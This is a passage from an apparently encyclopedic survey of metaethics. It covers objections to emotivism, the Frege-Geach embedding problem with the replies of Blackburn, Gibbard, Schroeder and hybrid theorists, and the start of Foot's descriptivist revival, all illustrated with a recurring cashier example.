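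Many philosophers have found such a person hard to believe in. *Emotivism and Internalism* (Mahon 2005) quotes W. D. Falk's 1945 example of a man who says he now knows why he ought to pay his bills but still has no incentive to pay them. Falk thought this an odd thing to say. In 1968, J. O. Urmson compared "wrong" with "poisonous". Someone with no will to live can rationally say that a drink is poisonous but that there is no reason not to drink it. Urmson thought nobody could rationally say the same of a drink it would be *wrong* to drink. Mahon notes, though, that "reason" here is best understood as justification. Nadia may accept that there is a justification for leaving the till alone and still not be moved by it.

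Hare, whose theory also ties moral judgement to action, faced a similar case. Philippa Foot argued that a shameless person can make a full moral judgement without endorsing the norms behind it. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, Hare replied that shamelessness is most probably a rejection of conventional morality. That reply fits a rebel, but it doesn't fit Nadia, who doesn't reject conventional morality and uses "wrong" just as Ruth does.

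An emotivist could instead say that Nadia has the attitude but something prevents it from showing, as a sedative can prevent coffee from waking a man up. This is a good account of someone with severe depression who still thinks she ought to visit her mother but cannot make herself want to go. It does not fit Nadia if she has never cared about such things.

Emotivists can also give up the link with motivation. Mahon argues that Ayer never endorsed it, and that Stevenson used it to argue for emotivism only once and later abandoned the argument. On a looser theory, "wrong" is a conventional way to express disapproval, much as "sorry" is a conventional way to express regret, and people can say "sorry" without regretting anything. But someone who does that is insincere, and Nadia doesn't seem to be. The amoralist is therefore a serious problem for emotivism unless there is an independent reason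 to deny that she makes moral judgements. Intuitions differ about whether she does, as psychologists have since confirmed by experiment. A goal theorist can say that Nadia does not care about the relevant ends, but must then explain why so few people are like her.

### The club and socialised medicine

Brandt objected in 1950 that Stevenson had defined a reason too broadly, using an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A man comes to disapprove of socialised medicine because he realises that his favourite club would expel him for expressing any approval of it. On Stevenson's theory, Brandt said, this consideration is as relevant to the ethical question as any other, though most people would say it is not relevant at all.

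Stevenson's reply, that calling a reason irrelevant is itself a moral judgement, fits the reaction of an outsider who disapproves of letting a club decide such a question. It is less convincing from the man's own point of view. Even if he loves the club so much that he approves of being swayed by it, the threat of expulsion still seems to have no bearing on whether socialised medicine is good. The threat gives him a motive for professing a view, and perhaps for trying to hold it, but it is not evidence for the view. An emotivist can condemn people who confuse such a motive with evidence, but has not yet explained what the confusion is.

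Brandt's example shows that Stevenson's theory is incomplete, but not that it is contradictory. A goal theorist can say that the man's club membership is irrelevant because it has almost no effect on whether socialised medicine serves the interests of patients and taxpayers. The theorist can't give this explanation if only the man's own ends count.

### Hare on telling and getting

Hare thought emotivists failed to distinguish telling someone to do something from getting them to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a speaker whose listener likes to annoy her by doing the opposite of what she asks. She says "Keep the window closed" because she wants him to open it. She has still *told* him to keep it closed, so the meaning of her words does not depend on the effect she wants.

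Advice and persuasion differ in the same way. Ruth can advise Omar even if he ignores her, but she has not persuaded him until he agrees with her. According to The Grice Club (2011), a blog summarising Hare's 1951 essay *Freedom of the Will*, Hare thought that people address advice to one another as free and rational beings, whereas persuasion works on the emotions. He thought that treating moral judgement as persuasion made ethics irrational, and he gave Stevenson's theory as an example.

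Stevenson has a partial defence. Emotive meaning, as he defined it, does not depend on a particular speaker's purpose, so the contrary listener is not a counterexample. But he still defined it as a power to produce effects, which does not explain why "Open the window" and "Keep the window closed" are inconsistent instructions even if they have no effect on anyone.

Hare (1952) sets out his own theory, prescriptivism, in *The Language of Morals*. He agrees with the emotivists that moral judgements guide action and do not merely describe it, but he explains the guidance by logic instead of influence. On his account, a person who accepts that he ought to do something must also accept an instruction to himself to do it. Hare adds that nobody sincerely accepts an instruction unless he acts on it when the time comes, provided that he can.

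One instruction can follow from another. If someone accepts "Take all the boxes to the station" and sees that this is one of the boxes, he is committed to taking it. Hare thought that people make moral decisions in a similar way, from principles together with facts. A person who accepts the principle "Never say what is false", and knows that a certain remark would be false, can conclude that he should not make it without anyone having to influence his feelings.

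Hare held that moral judgements also differ from ordinary commands because they are universalisable. Whoever judges that one person ought to do something must make the same judgement about anyone else in exactly the same kind of situation. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) Hare imagines a creditor who is inclined to say that he ought to have his debtor jailed, but who is himself in debt to a third man. If the creditor makes this judgement, he must also judge that the third man ought to have him jailed. If he cannot accept that, he has to withdraw his original judgement.

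This gives people a way to argue about values, which Ayer and Stevenson lacked. But Hare recognised that the argument would not persuade a fanatic who would accept being jailed himself for his principle. Hare also ties judgement to action even more tightly than Stevenson does, which makes it harder to explain amoralists and people who give in to temptation.

Atheist Ethicist (2019), a philosophy blog, objects that instructions usually have a goal, as a recipe for an omelette does, but that the goal of a moral instruction is hard to identify on Hare's account. A goal theorist would share this complaint, though Hare could answer that some principles serve no further goal. His distinction between telling someone to do something and getting them to do it still defeats any theory that equates the meaning of moral words with their influence on hearers. It does not affect goal-based accounts, because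 a statement about ends is true or false whether or not it influences anyone.

### MacIntyre on manipulation

MacIntyre thought that the confusion of reasons with influence had spread from philosophy into ordinary life. He argued that emotivism erases the distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative dealings. In Immanuel Kant's terms, people treat others as ends when they offer what they take to be good reasons and let the others assess them, and as means when they use whatever will work. MacIntyre argued that this distinction requires impersonal standards for judging reasons. Emotivists hold that there are none, and so, in the words of Dallas Baptist University's outline of *After Virtue*, "all social relations are manipulative". MacIntyre's typical modern figure is the manager, who takes the ends as given and considers only how to achieve them efficiently.

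One of MacIntyre's examples, which Mahon retells, comes from John Maynard Keynes's memories of Moore's admirers in the Bloomsbury group. They believed they were detecting a non-natural quality of goodness, but Keynes recalled that whoever spoke with the most conviction won the argument, and that Moore's gasps of incredulity and Lytton Strachey's grim silences were very effective. He concluded that emotivists had described fairly well what such people were *doing* with moral words, but had mistaken it for what the words mean.

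Stevenson can reply that he too distinguishes between kinds of argument. He thought that people who disagree may each be open to the other's influence, so that they exchange aims rather than compete. Ruth can tell Omar the truth, listen to his side and let her own attitude change, or she can lie to him and play on his fear of the owner. Emotivists can see this difference too, and they can condemn lying and intimidation.

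Emotivists cannot say that the condemnation rests on a standard independent of everyone's attitudes. MacIntyre is right about that, but it refutes emotivism only if such standards exist. Blanshard predicted that general acceptance of emotivism would be an international disaster, but even if believing the theory made people behave worse, that would not affect whether it is true.

MacIntyre's point about meaning is a more serious objection. "That is bad!" seems to appeal to an impersonal standard, whereas "I disapprove of this; do so as well" does not, and he thought that moral words get their prestige from this difference. If he is right, an emotivist who understands what people use moral words for should consider them seriously misleading and stop using them. None of the emotivists drew this conclusion. They could deny that the appeal is part of what "bad" means, but then they need another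 explanation of why "bad" carries more authority than "I disapprove".

A goal theorist can give Omar facts about ends and let him assess them, though the facts may not move him if he does not share the ends. MacIntyre's remedy is goal-based in a broad sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he drew on Aristotle to propose communities where people acquire the virtues and fulfil an innate human purpose.

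### Thinking that one may be wrong

Ruth might say "I think taking the money was wrong, but I may be mistaken." If she has only expressed disapproval, it is not obvious what she could be mistaken about.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson took up this problem in 1968. He suggested that Ruth could express her doubt by saying that many things she approves of may not be right, just as she might admit that many things she believes may not be true. She would then be showing that she is prepared to change her mind, because there may be considerations she has not yet met that ought to change it. She would also be letting her listeners know that she wants them to discuss her views rather than simply adopt them.

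Stevenson considered the objection that scientists are like portrait painters, who may fail to capture the sitter, while an emotivist seems to be like an abstract painter, who has no sitter to get wrong. He replied that scientists cannot compare their beliefs directly with the facts either. They gather reasons and worry about the ones they have missed, and people do the same in ethics. This is a fair account of how people check their views, but a scientist can weigh every available reason and still be wrong, because the facts may differ from what those reasons suggest. Stevenson does not say what the corresponding error would be in ethics.

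Simon Blackburn gave a fuller answer in *Ruling Passions* (1998). His project, quasi-realism, aims to justify talk of moral truth while starting from attitudes alone. On his account, when Ruth thinks she may be mistaken, she worries that some improvement in her would lead her to abandon her judgement. She may suspect that if she knew more about the cashier, or had more imagination, she would stop condemning the taking. Her own values determine which changes count as improvements. Four glasses of wine might also soften her verdict, but she does not think that wine improves her judgement, so this gives her no reason to doubt it. Blackburn can therefore distinguish discovering a mistake from merely changing one's mind.

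Andy Egan found a difficulty in this account, which he set out in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007).

1. On Blackburn's account, Ruth is mistaken in a moral conviction only if some change that she would regard as an improvement would lead her to give it up.
2. Suppose that one of her convictions is so fundamental that no such change would dislodge it.
3. Then she cannot think that this conviction is mistaken.
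4. Omar may have a conviction that would survive every change that *he* would regard as an improvement. Ruth can still think it mistaken, because she need not share his idea of an improvement.

So Ruth has to think that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but that she cannot. Nothing about her seems to justify this exception, and Omar could claim it for himself on the same grounds.

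Ruth can point out that she doesn't know which of her convictions would survive, so she can doubt any of them. This makes her much humbler, but she still cannot think "This would survive every improvement I could recognise, and it may still be wrong." People seem able to think this, for instance when they wonder whether their upbringing has corrupted their values beyond repair.

Lenman's *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) tries to make Egan's conclusion less troubling by considering what is bad about smugness and what the opposite virtue requires. Egan also assumed that quasi-realists have no alternative to Blackburn's account of doubt, and Ridge's *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015) tries to supply one. For now, emotivists and their successors can explain everyday moral doubt well but have difficulty explaining the most radical kind.

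Goal theorists can make sense of radical doubt if the relevant ends do not depend on Ruth, because she may then be wrong about what those ends are. If the relevant ends are just the ones she has in mind, she can be wrong about whether the taking served them, but not about whether they were the right ends to consider.

### Certainty and importance

Michael Smith argued against non-cognitivism in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002) on the grounds that people can be more or less sure of a moral judgement. He distinguished three ways in which such judgements vary.

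- **Certitude** is how confident a person is in the judgement.
- **Importance** is how good or bad she takes the thing to be.
- **Robustness** is how well her confidence would hold up under new information and further thought.

Ruth may be certain that taking a colleague's pen is slightly wrong. She may be only half convinced that eating meat is wrong, while thinking that if it is wrong, it is very wrong. Smith argues that moral judgements vary in certitude, importance and robustness, while desires vary only in strength and in how stable that strength is over time. Stability can represent robustness, but strength then has to represent both certitude and importance. Ruth's aversions to taking the pen and to eating meat might be equally strong, and their strength then would not show how the two judgements differ.

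A non-cognitivist might try to add a dimension by saying that to value something is to *desire to desire* it. Certitude could be the strength of the higher desire, and importance the strength of the desire that one wants to have. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, reports Smith's two objections to this. First, the assignment is arbitrary, since the two could as easily be swapped. Second, it gets motivation wrong, because a desire that someone merely wants to have doesn't motivate her. Only the higher desire would motivate her, so certitude would always outweigh importance. But a faint suspicion that something is terrible sometimes outweighs a firm conviction that something else is slightly bad.

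Lenman and Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, reply that a non-cognitivist may use beliefs as well as desires. In Ridge's version, someone who calls an action desirable expresses a favourable attitude towards doing whatever a certain kind of adviser would recommend, and a belief that such an adviser would recommend this action. Certitude is her confidence in the belief, and importance is how strongly she thinks the adviser would favour the action. Lenman replaces the adviser with an improved version of the speaker. He adds a further dimension, how much she *cares* about following her improved self, which helps to explain weakness of will.

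Ridge denies that these replies turn moral judgements into beliefs, because a moral judgement requires no particular belief. One speaker may look to an adviser who knows all the facts, another to one who loves justice, and a third to one who obeys God, depending on the speaker's attitude. He also denies that the belief settles whether the judgement is true. He can accept that someone calls truth-telling desirable because she believes that God favours it, without accepting that God's favour would make it desirable.

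These replies do not explain Ruth's confidence that she has chosen the right sort of adviser. Ridge grants that his account says little about this, but doubts that common sense recognises degrees of certainty about anything so abstract. His answer is less reassuring because Egan's objection arises from a similar kind of doubt, about one's most basic standards. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* explores a different reply, that attitudes have a dimension Smith overlooked. People can be torn between opposed feelings, a state that Spinoza compared to doubt.

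Smith's argument defeats a theory on which a moral judgement expresses one feeling with one intensity. It threatens Stevenson's Second Pattern less, because on that pattern Ruth both describes the taking and condemns it, and she can be more or less sure of the description and more or less hostile to what it describes. The argument does not affect goal theories. As MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain in *Metaethical Implications*, cognitivists can treat degrees of certainty in a moral judgement as ordinary degrees of belief, which vary independently of importance. Ruth's certitude is then her confidence that the taking frustrated the relevant ends, and the taking's importance is how badly it frustrated them.

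Sepielli (2012) argues in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* that Smith's problem is not an extra burden for non-cognitivists. He claims that any version of their theory with even a chance of solving the embedding problem, which concerns moral sentences that appear inside longer sentences, can also solve Smith's problem.

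## Moral sentences inside longer sentences, from 1960 on

Sepielli's reply to Smith helps non-cognitivists only if they can solve the embedding problem, which many philosophers regard as the most serious objection to their view. Ayer and Stevenson explained what Ruth does when she says "Taking that money was wrong." But people also say "If taking that money was wrong, the cashier should pay it back", which they can say without disapproving of the taking. The embedding problem is to explain what "taking that money was wrong" means in such a sentence, where it expresses no attitude.

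Ross noticed the difficulty in 1939. In *Naturalistic Definitions of ‘Right’*, a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics*, he discussed the positivist Rudolf Carnap's view that moral judgements are commands. "You ought to pay" could be taken for a command, but "He ought to pay", "You ought to have paid" and "If you had borrowed the money, you ought to have paid" could not. Ross argued that "ought" means the same in all these sentences, so if it does not express a command in some of them, it does not express one in any.

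Ayer could explain some of Ross's examples, because he did not think that all moral judgements were commands. He thought they could also express feelings, and people have feelings about the past and about those who are absent, though they cannot give orders to either. The sentences with "if" are harder for him to explain, because a speaker can use them without having the feeling.

### The cat and the little brother

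Two decades later, the British philosopher Peter Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, turned this into a general objection. He distinguished calling a thing bad from predicating "bad" of it. Someone who says "If gambling is bad, inviting people to gamble is bad" predicates "bad" of both activities but condemns neither. Geach thought it was too easy to invent theories that a word is used for something other than describing. As a parody, he offered the theory that to call people happy is to "macarize" them, as the Beatitudes do, rather than to describe them.

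His best-known example comes from Geach (1965), in *Assertion*. A father might reason as follows.

1. If it is bad to do a thing, it is bad to get your little brother to do it.
2. It is bad to torment the cat.
3. So it is bad to get your little brother to torment the cat.

Geach says that "bad" must have the same meaning all four times, but the argument is valid as long as two pairs match. "Bad" in the if-clause must mean what it means in line 2, or line 2 will not satisfy the condition that line 1 sets. "Bad" in the second half of line 1 must mean what it means in line 3, or the conclusion will be about something else. In each pair, the father asserts that something is bad in one place but not in the other.

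Emotivists can say that line 2 expresses disapproval of tormenting the cat and that line 3 expresses disapproval of getting the brother to do it. But the father condemns nothing in line 1, so an account of what people do when they *assert* that something is bad doesn't cover that line. If they add that "bad" is used differently in line 1, the argument equivocates. Woods (2017), in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares such an argument to inferring that Barclays is the shore of a lake because it is a bank and banks are the shores of lakes.

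Geach credited the underlying idea to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who held that a thought has the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. Philosophers therefore often call the embedding problem the Frege-Geach problem.

The American philosopher John Searle raised much the same objection in *Meaning and speech acts* (1962). He later pointed out that "If this is good, then we ought to buy it" does not mean "If I commend this, then we ought to buy it". Ring replies in *Meaning and Deeds* that "This is good" does not mean "I commend this" even when it stands alone, so Searle was testing the wrong paraphrase.

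Ring also uses Searle's account of promising against him. Searle thought that saying "I promise" is making a promise, and that to say "If he promises" is to suppose that someone performs this act. Ring suggests that to say "If the cake is good" is likewise to suppose that someone performs an act of commending. This is doubtful, because people sometimes commend bad cakes, so supposing that someone has commended a cake is not the same as supposing that it is good.

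Hare, whose prescriptivism was one of Geach's targets, gave a more influential reply in 1970. Someone who says "This is not green" does not call the thing green, yet nobody concludes that "green" means something different there than in "This is green". The word contributes the same thing to both sentences, and "not" accounts for the difference between them. Hare thought that "good" could work the same way.

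Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, accepts that this shows how "good" *could* keep its meaning, but most of the explanation is still missing. Non-cognitivists still have to say which attitude, or other state of mind, each longer sentence expresses, and why sentences with those meanings contradict or follow from one another as they do. Commands give them some encouragement, since "If it is raining, take an umbrella" makes sense. But a command can go only in the second half of such a sentence. "If take an umbrella, it is raining" is not English, whereas "wrong" can appear in either half.

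### How a goal-based account handles the argument

Suppose the father has in mind the end of sparing animals pain, and "bad" means "gets in the way of that end". His argument becomes:

1. If doing a thing gets in the way of sparing animals pain, so does getting your little brother to do it.
2. Tormenting the cat gets in the way of sparing animals pain.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat gets in the way of sparing animals pain.

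On a goal-based account, each clause is true or false whether or not anyone asserts it, and if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true, so the goal theorist needs no special account of "if".

But the goal has to stay the same throughout. Suppose the father also wants the house quiet while the baby sleeps, and the cat never makes a sound. He might then reason like this.

1. If doing a thing is bad *for keeping the house quiet*, getting your little brother to do it is bad *for keeping the house quiet*.
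2. Tormenting the cat is bad *for sparing animals pain*.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad *for keeping the house quiet*.

The premises are true, but the conclusion is false if the brother is as quiet as the cat. If the father leaves out the italicized words, this argument looks just like the valid one. Goal theorists who let the end vary with the conversation, as Finlay does in his end-relational theory, must therefore explain what keeps it fixed during an argument. Those who choose one end for all moral talk avoid this problem, but Moore's and Ayer's objections to definitions apply fully to them.

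The embedding problem favours descriptive theories over emotivism, but it doesn't help us choose among them. Geach's argument doesn't show that "bad" has anything to do with ends. A non-naturalist can explain the argument's validity just as easily by saying that "bad" stands for the same irreducible property each time, and even a subjectivist can explain it by taking "bad" to mean "disapproved of by me" throughout.

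### Blackburn's attitudes towards attitudes

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn suggested that a sentence with "if" expresses an attitude towards a combination of other attitudes. On Schroeder's version, the father's first premise expresses disapproval of this combination: disapproving of tormenting the cat while not disapproving of getting one's little brother to do it.

Suppose the father accepts both premises but not the conclusion. He disapproves of tormenting the cat but not of getting the brother to do it. He therefore has a combination of attitudes that he himself disapproves of. Blackburn says such a person has "a fractured sensibility". The father can repair it by accepting the conclusion or by giving up one of the premises, which are also the options logic allows him.

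This account was part of Blackburn's quasi-realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* explains that, to justify talk of moral truth, he had to show that inference and enough of the other uses of moral sentences make sense even if those sentences express only attitudes.

Critics replied that the father's fault is a vice, not an inconsistency. A man who disapproves of smoking and smokes anyway fails to live up to his own standards without contradicting himself. But someone who accepts Geach's premises and denies the conclusion does contradict himself, even if he doesn't care how people combine their attitudes. Woods adds that people may not disapprove of every inconsistency in their own minds. A sensible person may suspect that some of her many beliefs conflict and feel no shame about it.

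In 1996 Mark van Roojen showed that Blackburn's account would also make bad arguments valid. Suppose a tyrant will burn down a village unless everyone who disapproves of stealing also disapproves of whistling. It would then be wrong to disapprove of stealing and not of whistling. Stealing is also wrong, but it does not follow that whistling is. Yet on Blackburn's account, "It is wrong to disapprove of stealing and not disapprove of whistling" expresses the same attitude as "If stealing is wrong, whistling is wrong". If the second sentence supports the inference from "Stealing is wrong" to "Whistling is wrong", the first should as well.

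Some expressivists answer that a sentence's meaning depends on a narrower kind of expression than the everyday kind, so two sentences can express the same attitude in the everyday sense but differ in meaning. They must then describe the narrower kind without just stipulating that it gives the right results.

Blackburn had already revised his account in 1988, replacing disapproval of combinations of attitudes with commitments. Someone who says "Either taking the money was wrong or the owner had offered it" now commits herself to disapproving of the taking if she rules out the offer, and to believing that the owner made the offer if she rules out disapproving. This handles a sentence that is partly moral and partly factual, and it avoids van Roojen's objection because the speaker need not disapprove of any combination. But Blackburn still has to explain what it is to rule out disapproving of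 something, and why that conflicts with disapproving of it.

### Gibbard's worlds and norms

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard adapted a method that philosophers already used for factual sentences. The method represents what a sentence states as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, in which the sentence is true. "The till was locked" rules out every world in which the till was unlocked. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard paired each world with a complete system of norms, which forbids, permits or requires each possible act. A moral sentence rules out some of these pairs.

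A small example with two worlds and three systems of norms shows how this works. The entries give the status of the cashier's act.

| | Strict: never take money without asking | Lenient: take money only if nobody would advance it | Lax: always feel free to take money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner would have advanced the wages | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| The owner would not have advanced them | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

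Suppose Ruth accepts "If the owner would have advanced the wages, taking the money was wrong." This rules out only the pair in which the owner would have advanced the wages and the norms are lax. She then learns that the owner would have advanced the wages, which rules out the bottom row. Two pairs are left, and taking the money is forbidden in both, so it follows that taking it was wrong.

The same method covers "and", "or" and "not". A sentence with "and" keeps the pairs that both its parts keep, a sentence with "or" keeps the pairs that at least one part keeps, and a sentence with "not" keeps the pairs that the original sentence rules out. Two sentences are inconsistent if they keep no pair in common. In Geach's argument, the first premise rules out every system that forbids tormenting the cat but not getting one's little brother to do it. The second rules out every system that does not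 forbid tormenting the cat, so every remaining system forbids both.

Gibbard's method is a great improvement on Blackburn's first account, since it treats moral, factual and mixed sentences alike. But the American philosopher James Dreier noted that a believer in moral facts could use it too. If she is unsure which acts are wrong, she can treat each system of norms as a hypothesis about the moral facts. The method therefore does not show that moral judgements are attitudes. Gibbard must add that ruling out a system of norms differs from having a belief, and then say which attitude corresponds to each set of pairs. Schroeder and others think he takes this for granted in sentences containing "not".

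### Three places for "not"

Ruth says that taking the money was wrong and Omar says that it was not. An expressivist has to find an attitude for Omar that conflicts with Ruth's disapproval. Nicholas Unwin showed in 1999 that this is difficult because "not" can go in three places in "Ruth thinks that taking the money was wrong", but in only two in "Ruth disapproves of taking the money".

| What Ruth thinks | The same in terms of disapproval |
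|---|---|
| She does *not* think that taking the money was wrong | She does *not* disapprove of taking it |
| She thinks that taking the money was *not* wrong | ? |
| She thinks that *not* taking the money was wrong | She disapproves of *not* taking it |

The missing attitude is the one Omar expresses. It is more than a lack of disapproval, because a stranger who has never heard of the cashier doesn't disapprove either. It also isn't disapproval of leaving the money in the till, because Omar need not think the cashier had a duty to take it.

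Schroeder proves that if disapprovals conflict the way beliefs do, by having incompatible objects, then no other object of disapproval will work. Going to the cinema is a convenient example because normally neither going nor staying away is wrong.

1. "Going is wrong" expresses disapproval of going. To contradict it, "Going is not wrong" must express disapproval of something incompatible with going.
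2. Similarly, "Staying away is not wrong" must express disapproval of something incompatible with staying away.
3. Anything incompatible with going involves staying away, and anything incompatible with staying away involves going. So the objects of these two disapprovals are incompatible with each other.
4. It follows that "Going is not wrong" contradicts "Staying away is not wrong". But it doesn't, since both are true.

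Most expressivists have therefore introduced a second attitude, which Blackburn calls tolerance. Omar tolerates the taking and Ruth disapproves of it. Schroeder asks why these attitudes conflict. The belief that the till was locked conflicts with the belief that it was not, because they are the same attitude towards incompatible contents. Tolerance and disapproval are different attitudes towards the same thing, and expressivists seem simply to assume that they conflict.

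An account based on disapproval also has too few places for "and", "every" and the past tense. Thinking that everything is wrong, for example, differs from disapproving of doing everything. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept an endless hierarchy of attitudes and treat the conflicts between them as basic facts. Schroeder objects that this amounts to saying each sentence expresses whatever attitude would give it the right logic.

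Woods replies that conflicts between different attitudes are familiar, since nobody can comfortably approve and disapprove of the same thing. He also points out that philosophers have no good explanation of why incompatible *beliefs* conflict. This is a fair defence of one unexplained conflict between tolerance and disapproval, but a weaker one of a whole hierarchy, because those who explain logic by the contents of beliefs need to assume only one kind of conflict.

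Another approach is to look for the missing place in preference. Dreier suggested in 2006 that expressivists should distinguish being indifferent between two options from being undecided. Omar may have considered the cashier's options and settled on indifference, while the stranger is undecided. In 2015 Alex Silk used a similar idea to explain the logic of moral sentences by the rules for ordering preferences.

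### "Being for"

Although he was sceptical of expressivism, Schroeder worked out a more thorough solution in *Being For* (2008). He assumes a single basic attitude, being *for* something, and suggests that Ruth thinks an act is wrong when she is for blaming people for it. This adds a third place for "not", between "for" and "blaming".

- If Ruth does not think that taking the money was wrong, she is *not* for blaming people for taking it.
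- If she thinks that taking the money was not wrong, she is for *not* blaming people for taking it.
- If she thinks that not taking the money was wrong, she is for blaming people for *not* taking it.

On Schroeder's account, Ruth and Omar conflict in the same way as two people with inconsistent beliefs. They have the same attitude towards incompatible things, since she is for blaming and he is for not blaming. Schroeder therefore needs no separate attitude of tolerance and no hierarchy.

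To handle sentences with both moral and factual parts, this solution needs a strong claim about belief. "Either taking the money was wrong or the till was locked" has to express one state of mind. If its first half expressed being for something and its second half expressed an ordinary belief, the whole sentence would have no single kind of attitude to express. Schroeder therefore treats beliefs as cases of being for something too. On this view, Omar believes that the till was locked if he is for proceeding as if it was.

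The problem with "not" then arises again for beliefs. Someone who believes that the till was unlocked is for proceeding as if it was unlocked. This is more than not proceeding as if it was locked, since someone with no opinion doesn't proceed that way either. To make the two beliefs strictly incompatible, Schroeder gives each of them a second part. To believe that the till was locked, Omar must be for proceeding as if it was locked and also for *not* proceeding as if it was unlocked. For uniformity, every moral judgement needs two parts as well.

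Emotivists had set out to contrast moral judgements with beliefs about matters of fact, but in Schroeder's system even the belief that grass is green is at bottom a non-cognitive attitude. Schroeder also has to stipulate that this attitude, which he calls "being for", behaves logically as belief does. Woods observes that "being for" is a placeholder for some real attitude that expressivists have yet to identify. Schroeder expected trouble with tense, modals like "might" and "must", and quantifiers like "most", and he took this as evidence against expressivism. Many expressivists instead rejected his demand for a single attitude and went back to explaining logic by conflicts between several attitudes.

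### Adding a belief

Hybrid theorists try to avoid the problem by holding that a moral sentence expresses both a belief and an attitude, as Stevenson did in his Second Pattern. If the belief behaves like any other belief, perhaps it alone can explain why moral arguments are valid. Daniel Boisvert proposed in 2008 that "Tormenting the cat is bad" means roughly "Tormenting the cat is F; boo for things that are F!", where F is the same property for every speaker. Geach's argument then contains an ordinary valid argument about which things are F.

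In *The Case of the Disappearing Semicolon*, Sander argues that the belief is not enough. The father can deduce "Getting your little brother to torment the cat is F" from the descriptive halves of his premises, but on Boisvert's theory this is a description, not yet a moral judgement. To reach a moral conclusion, he has to detach "boo for things that are F" from a premise and attach it to this description. Sander asks what rule allows him to join a boo to a statement. If "and" can join them, it is unclear why "if" cannot join two boos. If it can, the older expressivists could write "If boo to tormenting the cat, then boo to getting your little brother to do it" and would not need the belief.

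Boisvert can answer that the same boo accompanies every line of the argument, including the one with "if". Anyone who accepts the premises therefore already has the attitude that the conclusion requires. The father must then have both the belief and the dislike that make up the conclusion, but Sander objects that someone might have both without putting them together. People also fail to put two beliefs together, so such lapses are not a special problem for hybrid theories. Boisvert still has to explain how a belief and a dislike combine into the single thought that something is bad.

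Reports of other people's opinions raise another difficulty for hybrid theories. Insults are a natural model for these theories, because they describe and disparage at once. But if Ruth says "Omar thinks that Miss Jones is an old maid", Ruth herself seems to insult Miss Jones, whereas she can say "Omar thinks that the taking was wrong" without committing herself to disapproving of the taking.

Hybrid theorists also disagree about F. If F is the same for everyone, they have to say which property it is, and Moore's open question argument applies to their answer. Ridge and others let F depend on what the speaker approves or disapproves of. On this view, if the father's attitudes change halfway through the argument, "bad" stands for one property in the first premise and another in the second, and he equivocates just as he would if he changed his end. People who mean different properties by "bad"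 may also fail to communicate.

Woods wonders how much of non-cognitivism is left if the belief alone explains the logic of moral sentences. Someone could hold instead that moral sentences state beliefs and that speakers merely suggest their attitudes, as they suggest many other things in conversation. Finlay defends a goal-based account of this kind.

### Truth on the cheap

Minimalism about truth is the view that calling a sentence true does no more than affirm it. In the 1990s some philosophers thought this view would solve the embedding problem. If Ruth can call her verdict true, it seems that expressivists can explain "if", "or" and valid argument in terms of truth, as everyone else does.

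Dreier invented a word to show why this is not enough. Suppose people shout "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention, and later begin to say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. A minimalist can add that "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo. But nobody learns from this what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means. We understand the grammar and the speaker's purpose in using the short sentence, but we still don't know what we would be supposing in the longer one. Schroeder makes the simpler point that the embedding problem is about what longer sentences mean, and he can state it without using the words "true" and "false".

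Minimalism helps quasi-realists explain why people call moral judgements true. But if it also applies to the words "fact", "belief" and "property", Blackburn can agree that Ruth *believes* that the taking was wrong and that its wrongness is a *fact*, so he can no longer distinguish himself from a descriptivist by denying these things, as Ayer could.

Expressivists and descriptivists still differ in how they explain the meaning of Ruth's words. An expressivist explains it by the attitude that people use such words to express and, unlike a descriptivist, does not mention anything that "wrong" stands for. Some recent expressivists, including Ridge, try to explain only how moral sentences get their meanings, and leave the meanings themselves to ordinary semantics.

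This is a real disagreement with goal theorists, but it is less clear how an expressivist of this kind differs from a non-naturalist who accepts minimalism and says nothing about how people detect moral facts. Woods also suspects that the approach moves the embedding problem without solving it. If an attitude gives "Taking the money was wrong" its meaning, expressivists still have to explain why the sentence behaves after "if" exactly as a description would.

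Mark Kalderon's fictionalism (2005) separates meaning from attitude differently. He holds that moral sentences are descriptive, so Geach's argument is valid for ordinary reasons, but that people who accept these sentences do not believe them. On his view, people have attitudes other than belief and use moral sentences much as they use sentences in a story. Kalderon must then explain why people reason so carefully about a fiction. Critics reply that any good explanation would let quasi-realists solve the embedding problem too.

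In 2023 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reported that philosophers disagreed even about what a solution would have to do. Some want a proof that moral arguments are valid, while others want to explain why people reason as they do, or why it is rational for them to. No solution is generally accepted as of 2026. Most of the work has been on "if", "not" and "or". Expressivists must also explain sentences such as "Omar wonders whether the taking was wrong" and "Omar hopes that it wasn't", but Schroeder saw very little progress on these in 2008.

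## Moral claims as facts about ends, from 1958 on

While expressivists tried to explain how moral sentences work inside longer ones, other philosophers revived the idea that moral sentences describe something. Philippa Foot, then at Oxford, began the revival with *Moral Arguments* (1958). She objected that, on Stevenson's and Hare's theories, a person may give any fact as a reason for calling an act good, and may accept every fact that someone else offers and still reject the conclusion.

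Foot's counterexample was the word "rude". It expresses disapproval, as "wrong" does, but speakers cannot decide for themselves what counts as evidence of rudeness. Roughly, behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone who grants that a remark did this cannot deny that it was rude. Someone who calls it rude to walk slowly up to a front door, but sees no offence or disrespect in it, has misunderstood the word rather than applied unusual standards of rudeness.

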